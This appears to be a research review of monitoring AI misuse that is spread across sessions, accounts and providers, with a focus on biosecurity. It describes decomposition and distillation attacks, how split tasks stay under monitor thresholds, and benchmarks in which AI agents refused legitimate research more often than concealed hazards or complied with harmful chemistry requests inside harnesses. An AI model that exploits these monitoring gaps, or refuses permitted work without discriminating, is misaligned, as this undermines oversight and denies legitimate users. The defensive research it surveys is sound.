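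The instructions describe known harms, but the model is also supposed to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the instructions did not specifically cover and which an inventory would have missed if it had no entry for them.

Reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether an interaction was harmful. But a summary can be complete by that standard and still omit a detail that matters only in combination with another session. Sumers and colleagues also checked the usage reports against human judgement, but they publish no recall or false-positive rate for them, so readers cannot compare the method with Magnet or the buffer.

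OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrower memory that is already in use. When a conversation raises a serious safety concern, a model writes a short factual note that ChatGPT can use in the same user's later conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often responses are still unsafe.

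The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could affect how ChatGPT treats an innocent user until the note expires, though testers had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the notes. The method doesn't yet cover biology or cybersecurity, though OpenAI says it may explore them in future. In those areas, the parts of a task may contain no sign of distress or hostility for a note to record.

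### Linking and storing the sessions

All of these memories depend on the provider knowing which sessions belong to the same person. The provider may not know this if someone has several accounts, or if people use the model through another company's app. Such an app may have thousands of users, but all their requests reach the provider through the app developer's account. OpenAI therefore recommends, but doesn't require, that developers attach a stable identifier for each end user to every request. Without these identifiers, merging the app's sessions by OR could combine A from one customer with C and D from two others and flag a plan that none of them had.

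A mistaken flag can also be hard to undo. OpenAI completely blocks an identifier after detecting a policy violation with high confidence, and says it currently cannot unblock it. For ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process with more human judgement, in which trained reviewers consider a flagged user's behaviour over time and users can appeal against a ban.

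Some business customers require that the provider store none of their conversations, which rules out most kinds of provider-side memory. In November 2026, Anthropic released a system for these customers for public testing that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*; Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). An inventory might also suit these customers because it contains no text, but a provider that held only its zeros and ones would have to ask the customer for the original session whenever someone disputed an entry.

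## What can be detected when the work is spread over many accounts?

A memory of one user's sessions stops working when that person spreads the work over several accounts. The provider can still search all its traffic for related requests, or collect evidence about which accounts belong together. Both approaches affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

### Grouping related requests as they arrive

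The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026, with the 2025 espionage campaign as a motivating case, groups requests by content, whoever sent them. It relies on the parts of an attack keeping some resemblance to one another because they serve the same goal. Each new request goes through up to four stages:

1. A standard monitor reads the request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
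2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centres of existing clusters of earlier traffic from all accounts. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If enough suspicion has gathered, a language-model judge reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and allows or refuses it.

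If e is the new embedding and c_j is the centre of cluster j, the nearest cluster is the one with the largest dot product ⟨e, c_j⟩. If even that product is below a set threshold, e starts a new cluster.

A request can reach the judge if its own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal. It can also reach the judge if the cluster's k highest scores add up to more than a threshold, provided that at least k earlier requests each scored above a minimum.

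Suppose k is 4, the threshold is 2.0 and the minimum is 0.4 (all invented numbers). A cluster of four requests from different accounts, with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, totals 2.1, so the next request to join it goes to the judge. None of the four would have justified a refusal on its own. The system removes duplicates, so one request sent repeatedly can't fill the cluster.

The judge is instructed to treat matching evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises. Even so, the monitor's decision to refuse a user's request now depends partly on what other people have asked, and the user cannot know that.

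The method needs parts that are similar enough to share a cluster and at least mildly suspicious. It would do little to detect steps like A and B in the earlier example, because their separate scores would not add up to a suspicious total.

### Why the delay is small

A provider could regroup all its earlier traffic whenever a request arrives, but the computation would grow with the square of the number of transcripts. Comparing the new request with every earlier transcript takes less computation but is still slow. Brown and colleagues compare it only with the cluster centres. If N is the number of earlier transcripts, M the number of clusters and d the length of an embedding, the computation for each method grows as follows.

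| Method | Cost per request | With 1,000,000 transcripts in 2,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Regroup everything | d × N² | About a trillion comparisons |
| Compare with every transcript | d × N | 1,000,000 comparisons |
| Compare with cluster centres | d × M, plus M log M for sorting | 2,000 comparisons, plus sorting |

The judge is the slowest stage, but few requests reach it, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than they would with the standard monitor alone. People who work on computer security will probably wait more often than others, because their requests are likely to be near suspicious clusters.

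### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues inserted 50 distributed attacks into recorded sessions of coding and web agents, and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. The attacks were attempts at security exercises that require an agent to exploit a deliberately vulnerable system. The researchers treated these exercises as forbidden for the test, but did not suggest that real providers should refuse them. Both the standard and the stateful monitor used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025.

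An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

| Harmless traffic, relative to harmful | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
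| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, more sensitive setting | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times, more sensitive setting | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor does better at both traffic levels, but Brown and colleagues say its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The figures don't show this directly, because the lead is 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower level and about 11 at the higher one, and the false-positive rates differ.

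At the more sensitive setting, the time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, roughly 30% less than the 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. However, an operator can't get both this reduction and the 1.47% false-positive rate. The measure also counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the reduction comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner. An attack may still do serious harm within 25 steps.

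In one stream, the 272 harmful conversations were mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, about 400 of the harmless conversations would be wrongly interrupted. Misuse is probably much rarer in real traffic. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, the same rate would lead to about 1,470 wrong interruptions and at most one correct interruption per 100,000 conversations.

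A stronger model would probably improve both monitors, so the size of the gap between them today is uncertain. The choice of attacks also matters, because exercises of one type may resemble each other more than the parts of a real operation do, which would make them easier to cluster. But a class of students working on the same exercise would also send similar requests from many accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor "helps to catch but does not solve distributed cyber misuse".

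### Harmless groups that look coordinated

The student example illustrates a general problem. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied campaigns that copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts and training another model on those answers. The individual questions are harmless, so suspicion scores help little. A monitor has to detect that a group of accounts is sending questions on unusually similar topics.

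Ordinary users also form such groups, for instance when hundreds of students ask about the same homework problem before a deadline. Khilar therefore argues that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group that week. The monitor gives every group a score and flags any group above a threshold B. To limit false alarms to a share α of weeks, the provider must set B so that the highest-scoring harmless group exceeds it in only that share of weeks. The monitor misses any campaign that scores below B, however many accounts it uses.

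If some harmless groups behave exactly like the campaign, there is a limit that no better algorithm can remove. Let π be the share of weeks in which such a group appears. Then

chance of detecting the campaign in a given week ≤ α / π.

If look-alike groups appear in 20% of weeks and false alarms are limited to 1% of weeks, a monitor can detect the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. This matters for dual-use research, where several legitimate teams may well ask the same questions as someone with a harmful purpose.

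Khilar tested detectors on real chat logs, treating each internet address as an account. On 17 weeks of data reserved for a final test, the detectors caught the most distinctive campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time had caught almost none in earlier tests. But the campaign's accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each sample. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector combined good detection with an acceptable false-alarm rate, and fifty accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%.

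This suggests that similarity alone won't find a small group in a large service. That doesn't contradict the results of Brown and colleagues, whose monitor also used suspicion scores. Harmless groups that ran a standard mathematics test through the model from several accounts set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. Harmless accounts were also more coordinated in the later logs than in the earlier ones, so a provider would have to keep remeasuring its traffic.

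The detectors were more useful once other evidence had linked some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96% to 100% of the total. The conditions were favourable, since the size of the campaign was known and the threshold was chosen using the correct answers. Still, a provider may be able to trace a group after identifying only some of its accounts.

### What could link the accounts

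Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that request records alone are not enough to tell whether unlinked accounts share their answers. They suggest adding outside evidence, such as payment details, reputation or privacy-preserving credentials, but acknowledge that this makes access harder. The table compares the main kinds of outside evidence.

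| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and timing | Accounts run from the same equipment | A whole university may share an address | Records of where and when people work |
| Payment details | One source pays for several accounts | A laboratory may pay for all its staff, and cards can be stolen | A name attached to every question, and no access without a card |
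| Identity documents | One person opened several accounts | Documents can be false, and one account can serve many people | Loss of anonymity |
| Institutional affiliation | A known organisation vouches for the user | Members can misuse their access | No access for people without an institution |
| Privacy-preserving credentials | One person holds several accounts, without revealing who | The result is only as reliable as the issuer | No access for people whom no issuer recognises |

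Evidence that links accounts has helped identify who is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy Claude, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and produced more than 16 million exchanges in total. The company attributed the campaigns to particular AI developers using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

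Those campaigns were enormous, though. A harmful task split over five accounts would leave far fewer traces of this kind, and a shared card or address would be weaker evidence because many households and offices share one too. As in its other reports, Anthropic describes only campaigns it found.

Identity and payment evidence is also less reliable against organised groups than it may seem. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes networks that opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards. One account in the report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning that account would cut off all of them for one customer's actions.

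A provider can also run an experiment to test whether accounts are linked. Khilar simulated slowing down a suspected group of accounts at random times to see whether its work moved to other accounts. The test detected every simulated campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged a legitimate team with an ordinary backup arrangement in 82% to 98% of runs. It also took twelve weeks, far too long for an attack that an agent can finish in hours.

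### Privacy, anonymity and access

Linking accounts by identity ties everything a person has asked to their name. Someone investigating a powerful employer, or living under a government that watches dissidents, may have good reason to avoid that. Even if the provider behaves well, a data breach or a court order could expose the record.

Grouping requests by content doesn't require names, but it still creates privacy risks. In the design by Brown and colleagues, the judge reads excerpts from several customers' conversations to decide about one of them. Khilar warns that systems which pool everyone's queries can leak information about them through side channels, meaning clues in how the system behaves. Khilar also recommends human review before any enforcement, but a reviewer who checks a cluster has to read conversations from people who may be unconnected.

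Services that store no conversations avoid much of this, but they can also conceal misuse. Anthropic found a platform that used such a service to hide the content of its requests. Anthropic argues that safe access to the most sensitive biology will require keeping some data, along with evidence from accounts and institutions that a user is legitimate. That conclusion is reasonable given its cases, though Anthropic would itself hold the data.

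Checks on institutional affiliation are hardest on people who have none. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited those routes. Students and small teams depend on the same routes. A rule that accepted only university or company affiliations would exclude independent researchers such as Khilar, whose study is among the most informative on this problem, while a state laboratory with a harmful programme could provide all the right documents.

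Companies can reduce these burdens by asking for more evidence of identity only when the risk is greater. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. This way, most users never have to show a document. But a task split well across accounts gives few signs of abuse, so the people who most need checking may never be asked to verify their identity.

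The alternative is to check people before giving them access to the riskiest capabilities. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out this principle for the company's vetted cybersecurity programme. According to Mitchell's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (2026), individual members also had to protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey by September 2026 or return to ordinary access. A passkey of this kind is a login credential stored on a physical device. It doesn't show why its holder wants access, but it makes the account much harder to steal, so evidence linked to the account is more likely to be about the right person.

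Universal identity checks seem hard to justify for everyday use. They would take anonymity from everyone, and organised groups already get around them with false documents. Checks are easier to justify for a small set of dangerous capabilities, if independent researchers have some way to qualify for access.

### Work spread over several companies

A company can know exactly who its customers are and still not know what they do elsewhere. Suppose a harmful task has parts A, B and C, and one person takes each part to a different company. All three companies may know that person's name, but each has a record of only one harmless request. If the person instead uses an open-weight model for part C, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, no company has a record of that part.

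Some operators combine Claude with other models. The dating-app company in Anthropic's September report used Claude for its invented people, another developer's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and a third model for pictures. In another case, a developer of military targeting software connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic learned of these other models, presumably because the operators had also used Claude to build the software around them, but it could not monitor what those models produced.

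Companies can fill some of the gap by telling one another what they find. The main arrangement is a voluntary agreement from March 2025 between the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six participants. They may share details of suspected attackers and information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in models, but may use all of this only for safety and security.

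The narrow scope helps protect users, since it is much less intrusive than pooling customer records. It also reflects legal limits, because the companies are competitors and the Frontier Model Forum had to design the system to comply with antitrust law. The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear liability or commercial harm.

But this kind of sharing depends on a company already considering something worth reporting, and nobody would report part A by itself. Reports can therefore help companies follow a known attacker from one service to another, but they are unlikely to reveal a split task that none of the companies has noticed. Companies could find more by comparing all their customers' requests, but the loss of privacy would be very hard to justify for a few rare cases.

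Little is public about how well the sharing works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that the forum plans a trial with AI companies outside it. It gives no count of attackers found this way. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for its own exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). None of these arrangements can recover requests made to a model running on someone's own computer.

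Governments may know about attackers whom no company has recognised, but they don't always have a way to tell companies. Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the US government and industry have fairly well-developed channels for sharing information about cyberattacks, at least when it is unclassified, but no established mechanism for biological risks. Several policy institutes have proposed more structured channels, including a single federal office to collect information about AI risks. Without such a channel, a company has to judge an ambiguous biology project mostly from the work itself.

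## How recognisable are dangerous research workflows?

Research is probably the hardest kind of work to judge from its record, because a project to cure a disease can share methods, tools and questions with a project to spread one. A monitor may be able to tell what capability a project will give the user but have little evidence of why the user wants it.

### Capability without purpose

In the earlier example, finding both step A and step B was evidence of harm because harmless runs rarely contained both. But legitimate research often needs both steps, for the same scientific reasons as harmful research. The pair is then about equally common in both kinds of research, so reading the whole run does little to tell them apart.

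As an invented example, suppose a service hosts 100,000 research projects. Five are harmful, and 500 of the legitimate ones use the same methods to reach the same capability. A monitor that identified every project's methods and capabilities correctly would flag all 505. Its recall would be 100% and its false-positive rate 0.5%, but only about 1% of its flags would be correct. More scientific knowledge wouldn't help, because the monitor already makes no scientific errors. An inventory of the capabilities a user has collected has the same limit.

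Anthropic, whose September 2026 report includes five biological cases, gives the example of a highly lethal toxin that several countries pursued as a weapon and that doctors now use in tiny doses against migraines. Even the people doing the research may not know what it is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive and would have given a monitor honest but wrong answers about its purpose.

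Open malice is rare and not very informative about the worst cases. Anthropic regards it as a sign that a user is unsophisticated, so a monitor that relies on it will probably catch the people least able to do serious harm.

### What a monitor could look for

A monitor might recognise a forbidden end product, a suspicious combination of steps, or signs that the user is concealing something.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who may set it off innocently |
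|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden end product | Work on a known weapon or a restricted agent | New hazards that are on no list | People developing treatments and detection methods |
| Combination of steps | A plan that no single step reveals | Plans nobody has thought to describe | Teams whose ordinary work follows the same pattern |
| Concealment | A user with something to hide | Work at a respectable institution under a plausible description | People protecting their privacy, a patent or their access to the service |

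End products are the easiest to define, because experts can list known weapons. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic says the classifier does this well, but the company deliberately leaves most research on new compounds that could become either a medicine or a poison unrestricted.

A request's stated purpose can affect even this kind of classifier. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes BioSafe-Guard, which refused 98.9% of the hazardous prompts in its own test and 1.0% of 300 harmless prompts about proteins. When hazardous requests were framed as legitimate research, it detected 92.0% of them, so the share it missed rose from 1.1% to 8%.

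*BioTIER* (2026) describes two common policies for biology questions. One is to refuse broad categories of them for safety, and the other is to allow most of them for usefulness. Neither involves the harder task of telling one project from another.

### Caution and discrimination

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do that job. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks. The 61 routine tasks are analyses adapted from published research, and many contain alarming words such as "pathogen". The 46 red-team tasks are fictional requests that resemble real research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file, so an agent has to analyse the data to find it.

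The researchers ran ten models from four companies. Some ran in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), which made 16 configurations in all. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine, legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with concealed hazards. Claude Opus models refused the most in both groups. Nearly every configuration refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones, and the gap grew as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3.

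A high refusal rate is a measure of caution. Discrimination is the ability to refuse the right things, and one way to measure it is Youden's J:

J = recall − false-positive rate.

A system that refuses 70% of requests at random has a J of 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. If refusing a routine task counts as a false positive, nearly all 16 configurations have a negative J, which is worse than guessing.

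Configurations that refused hazardous tasks more often also refused routine ones more often, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation alone doesn't rule out good discrimination, since lowering any monitor's threshold makes it flag more of everything. Together with the negative J, though, it suggests that the configurations differ mostly in how cautious they are, and hardly at all in how well they distinguish hazardous tasks from routine ones.

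The test's design explains some of this. Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks are full of them. A filter that reacts to words will therefore do worse here than on real traffic, where dangerous requests probably contain more alarming words than ordinary ones. The researchers also don't claim that the routine tasks are perfectly safe. They let each developer decide how many to refuse, but point out that refusing them applies a stricter standard than the journals that published the original work did.

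Most refusals came from filters that the providers run separately from the model, usually before the model starts to reason. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues infer that such filters respond to the wording of a request, whereas in the hazardous tasks the danger was in the data.

The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable, instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were given the tasks to do. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that reasoning could help. However, it is weak evidence that the agents got better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones, because in one harness GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the routine tasks. Asking about risk may just have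 made it more cautious about everything. The filters also blocked so many requests that few judgements were left to analyse.

About 10% of the study's 5,136 runs produced no usable result, and the researchers counted these as not blocked, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat higher. Only two of the tasks are public, which is a reasonable precaution but means outsiders cannot check how recognisable the concealed hazards are.

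Models seem much better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones when the request makes the danger explicit. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set differed only in the target protein, which ranged from an ordinary human one to one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Grok 4.20 discriminated best, with a J of 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the most dangerous targets, so its additional refusals were presumably of safer requests.

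But these prompts differ in subject, not in the user's purpose. A team developing a treatment may have to name the same target as someone developing a weapon. A high J in this test means a model recognises dangerous subjects, which helps to identify forbidden end products but helps much less with identifying harmful projects.

### Carrying a warning through a project

Both tests use single tasks. Wintermute and colleagues expect real misuse of agents to involve many exchanges, with laboratory results in between. A monitor therefore needs a way to connect the stages of a project.

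In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for agents that develop an idea, run experiments, write up the results and review them. An earlier system, SafeScientist, checked each of these four stages separately. If it detected a danger in the idea, it did not pass the warning to the check on the experiment.

SciTrace passes a risk state from one stage to the next. At each stage, the agent's language model reads the current work, all earlier warnings and some relevant safety checks from memory, and assigns one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "block". The overall level is the highest assigned so far, and it rises one step when certain kinds of risk occur together. Because later stages cannot lower it, a mistaken warning about the idea will also affect how the system treats the experiment and the paper.

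SciTrace also checks every tool call before it executes. A language model reads the proposed call together with the history of earlier calls, and the system computes a score:

s = 0.4h + 0.4c + r.

Here h is 1 if the research request is harmful and 0 if not, and c is 1 if the calls together form a dangerous sequence and 0 if not. r is 0 for a call that is safe by itself, 0.1 for an uncertain one and 0.2 for an unsafe one. The system blocks the call if s is above 0.5, steers the agent towards a safer alternative if s is between 0.4 and 0.5, and allows the call if s is lower.

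If the request looks harmless and each call is safe by itself, but the sequence is dangerous, s is exactly 0.4. SciTrace therefore redirects the agent without blocking it. That seems reasonable, because a legitimate researcher could produce the same evidence.

Swaminathan and colleagues tested the system on SciSafetyBench, which contains 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks involving risky tool use, in six scientific fields. The table shows what each mechanism contributed when the agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B.

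| System | Safe tool calls | Tasks rejected | Overall research score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeScientist | 78.1% | 87.0% | 3.50 |
| With the risk state only | 79.2% | 89.5% | 3.58 |
| With the tool check only | 89.7% | 86.8% | 3.55 |
| With both (SciTrace) | 92.5% | 93.0% | 3.72 |

Across four models, SciTrace raised the share of safe tool calls by an average of 14.3 percentage points, with most of the gain coming from the tool check. When another agent in the discussion tried to talk the system into harmful work, SciTrace resisted 65.2% of attempts, compared with 39.1% for SafeScientist.

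The closest result to a test of decomposition attacks comes from 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every tool call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace blocked or redirected at least one call in 63 of them (78.8%). With only 80 tasks, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 87%. The observed rate was lowest in information science (nine of 14), where the danger often lay in combining personal data. The sequences averaged 3.5 tool calls and none had more than seven, so they were much shorter than a research project that takes an agent days.

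With SciTrace, the benchmark's overall score for research quality rose slightly for all four models, though each project took 37% to 44% longer. Stricter settings seemed to reduce quality. As the researchers lowered the blocking threshold from 0.7 to 0.3, the overall score fell from 3.78 to 3.63, while the share of safe tool calls rose from 88.8% to 94.1%.

Small differences between those settings may be noise. The formula cannot produce a score between 0.6 and 0.8, so thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 should block the same calls, yet the reported shares of safe calls differ by two points. GPT-4o graded both safety and quality, and on a small sample its grades matched human grades less closely in physics and materials science than in biology and chemistry.

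A more serious limitation is that every task in SciSafetyBench is high-risk, so the results include no false-positive rate. A system that stopped every project would reject 100% of these tasks. Swaminathan and colleagues checked for indiscriminate refusal and found that direct refusals rose by only 5.9 points, while safe redirections and safe completions rose more. These figures still cover only risky work, so operators can't use them to estimate how often SciTrace would disrupt ordinary work.

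One of the paper's successes illustrates the concern. The project's stated aim was to find new treatments for drug-resistant infections, and SciTrace steered the agent towards a harmless organism. Many hospitals and universities legitimately pursue that aim, and a result from a harmless organism could be much less useful to them.

### Do agents keep their model's caution?

SciTrace relies on the agent's own language model to recognise danger, so it matters whether a model is as careful inside an agent as it is alone. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four GPT models on 50 openly harmful chemistry requests, with and without five harnesses built for scientific work. A request counted as successful if at least one of three attempts produced harmful help.

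The harness sometimes made a large difference. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the requests by itself, 2% in one harness and 72% in another. GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in the study, complied with at most 4% in any harness. When the attacker adapted to the agents' replies, success rates rose from 2% to between 38% and 60% for GPT-5.5 and from 2% to between 8% and 30% for GPT-6 Luna.

The cause is unclear. Switching off some of the tools or the memory in two of the harnesses changed little. Scientific ability doesn't explain the pattern either, since compliance rose in one harness that improved GPT-5.2's answers to difficult science questions and in another that made them much worse. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response was harmful, and no chemist checked whether the answers would have worked.

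The study measured compliance and did not test a monitor. Its requests were also openly harmful, so they lacked the ambiguity that makes research difficult to judge. It does show that a provider cannot treat an agent's willingness to help as evidence that the work is harmless, even if the underlying model is good at refusing. GPT-5.2 explicitly refused 98.7% of the requests by itself but only 18.7% in one harness.

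Other work suggests the problem extends beyond chemistry. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 disciplines, reports that agents that can carry out extended research had harmfulness scores more than 32% higher. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that a coding agent carried out dual-use biology work without refusing or asking what the work was for.

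### The biological cases at Anthropic

Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence that people may have misused its models for biological weapons research. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. The table gives the five cases in general terms.

| Work | What raised suspicion | Why the aim remained unclear | What the biological classifier did |
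|---|---|---|---|
| A grant application to alter a virus's traits | A military institute behind apparently civilian research | Similar work can lead to better vaccines and treatments | Blocked it |
| Several weeks of planning virus experiments | A virus with pandemic potential, and a user who hid their location and identity | The work could help to spot dangerous natural strains early | Confined it to the company's weakest models |
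| A grant application on how some viruses escape the immune system | A newly created account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers | The application focused explicitly on weakening the virus | Allowed it |
| A collection of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | A state research programme, in a place where such work had already caused concern | The stated goal was new painkillers and other medicines | Allowed it |
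| The redesign of several toxins | A request to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague | The researcher presented the work as largely therapeutic | Allowed it |

In the first case, the classifier had already blocked every exchange, but Anthropic investigated because of the combination of content and institution. It discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with military links, covert access to Claude and other models. The operator was back within days of the ban. Reading one conversation more carefully would not have revealed the platform or the operator's return.

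The second case comes closest to a long research run. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about designing experiments, analysing data and writing. Labels in the data suggested that the group had physical samples of the virus. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, because the classifiers on its stronger models had limited the researcher to two weaker models.

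Concealment occurs throughout these cases, but much of it has an innocent explanation. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so scientists there have to hide their location to use it, whatever their research is for. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Since many harmless users presumably hide their location too, a hidden location is poor evidence of a harmful purpose.

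The request for vague progress reports is more suspicious because it concerns the research itself. But companies and defence laboratories routinely keep the details of legitimate work confidential.

Anthropic banned the researchers in the last two cases for using Claude from an unsupported region, so it did not have to decide whether their research was harmful. If a similar project were run from a supported region, Anthropic would have to make that decision using evidence it describes as ambiguous.

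Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of the scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names partly because of this uncertainty. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) also describes the five cases as potential misuse. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes further than the evidence, although the article reports that the company chose to be overly cautious.

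Anthropic concludes that no classifier can allow the good uses of such specialised research while blocking the bad ones, because a user's intent can't be reliably inferred from work this technical. That follows if legitimate and harmful projects leave identical records. But the company also says that exchanges which look beneficial can give clear warning signs when analysts consider them together and in context. Its own cases suggest that the context helped more than the biology, since the suspicious projects often stood out because of who was behind them and how they had obtained access.

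### Research runs that nobody has measured

An operator judging a monitor for long research runs would need to know its recall on harmful projects and its false-positive rate on legitimate projects of the same kind and length. Published tests provide only part of this information.

*BioFirewall* (2026) screens plans for rewriting genomes before anyone carries them out. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, so if those plans are representative, its rate of false refusals is probably no higher than about 1%. But the plans were variations on fixed templates, so they may not be representative, and the test didn't measure how many hazards the system would catch. SciTrace's results do cover hazards, but they don't show how often it would refuse legitimate work.

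| Test | Hazardous work | Comparable legitimate work | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute and colleagues | 46 tasks | 61 tasks | One task |
| Swaminathan and colleagues | 360 tasks | None | At most seven tool calls in the sequences SafeScientist missed |
| Lee and colleagues | 50 requests | None | One request |
| *BioFirewall* | None in this set | 288 plans | One plan |
| Pramod and colleagues, main set | 582 split-up tasks | 583 tasks, but not research resembling an attack | About 30 messages |

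The Oxford benchmark has the best timing data, but its split-up tasks cover agent misuse in general, so its detection rates may not apply to specialised science. Pramod and colleagues expect any benchmark to overestimate real safety, because nobody can list every harmful intent in advance and real attackers can be more inventive.

No published test gives a detection rate, together with a false-positive rate on similar legitimate work, for these kinds of research run:

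- projects that continue for weeks over many sessions, as in Anthropic's second biological case
- projects in which results from a physical laboratory come back to the agent and change its plan
- work in which an agent operates, modifies or builds specialised biological software
- research on new compounds, for which no list of forbidden end products exists
- projects that several researchers share, each with a separate account or a separate part of the work

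The gap for biological software may matter more in future. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents and biological tools may together have capabilities that are not apparent when developers evaluate each alone. Righetti and colleagues add that safeguards will probably need more work before they can tell harmful from legitimate coding in this area.

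AI companies have records of real long projects, which independent researchers lack. But Anthropic does not say how many of the roughly 35 research efforts it found had already set off an alarm, or how many others it missed, so its search of real traffic doesn't give a detection rate.

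## What do false alarms cost long scientific runs?

Without measured error rates for long research projects, two calculations on invented figures can still show how rare false alarms would have to be.

### How many alarms would be correct?

Suppose a provider hosts a million runs, ten of them harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless runs. Its precision is 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09%. If b is the base rate, r the recall and a the false-positive rate, then

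precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·a).

When misuse is this rare, better recall hardly improves precision. A monitor that caught all ten harmful runs would still have a precision of only 0.1%. For half the monitor's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million harmless runs.

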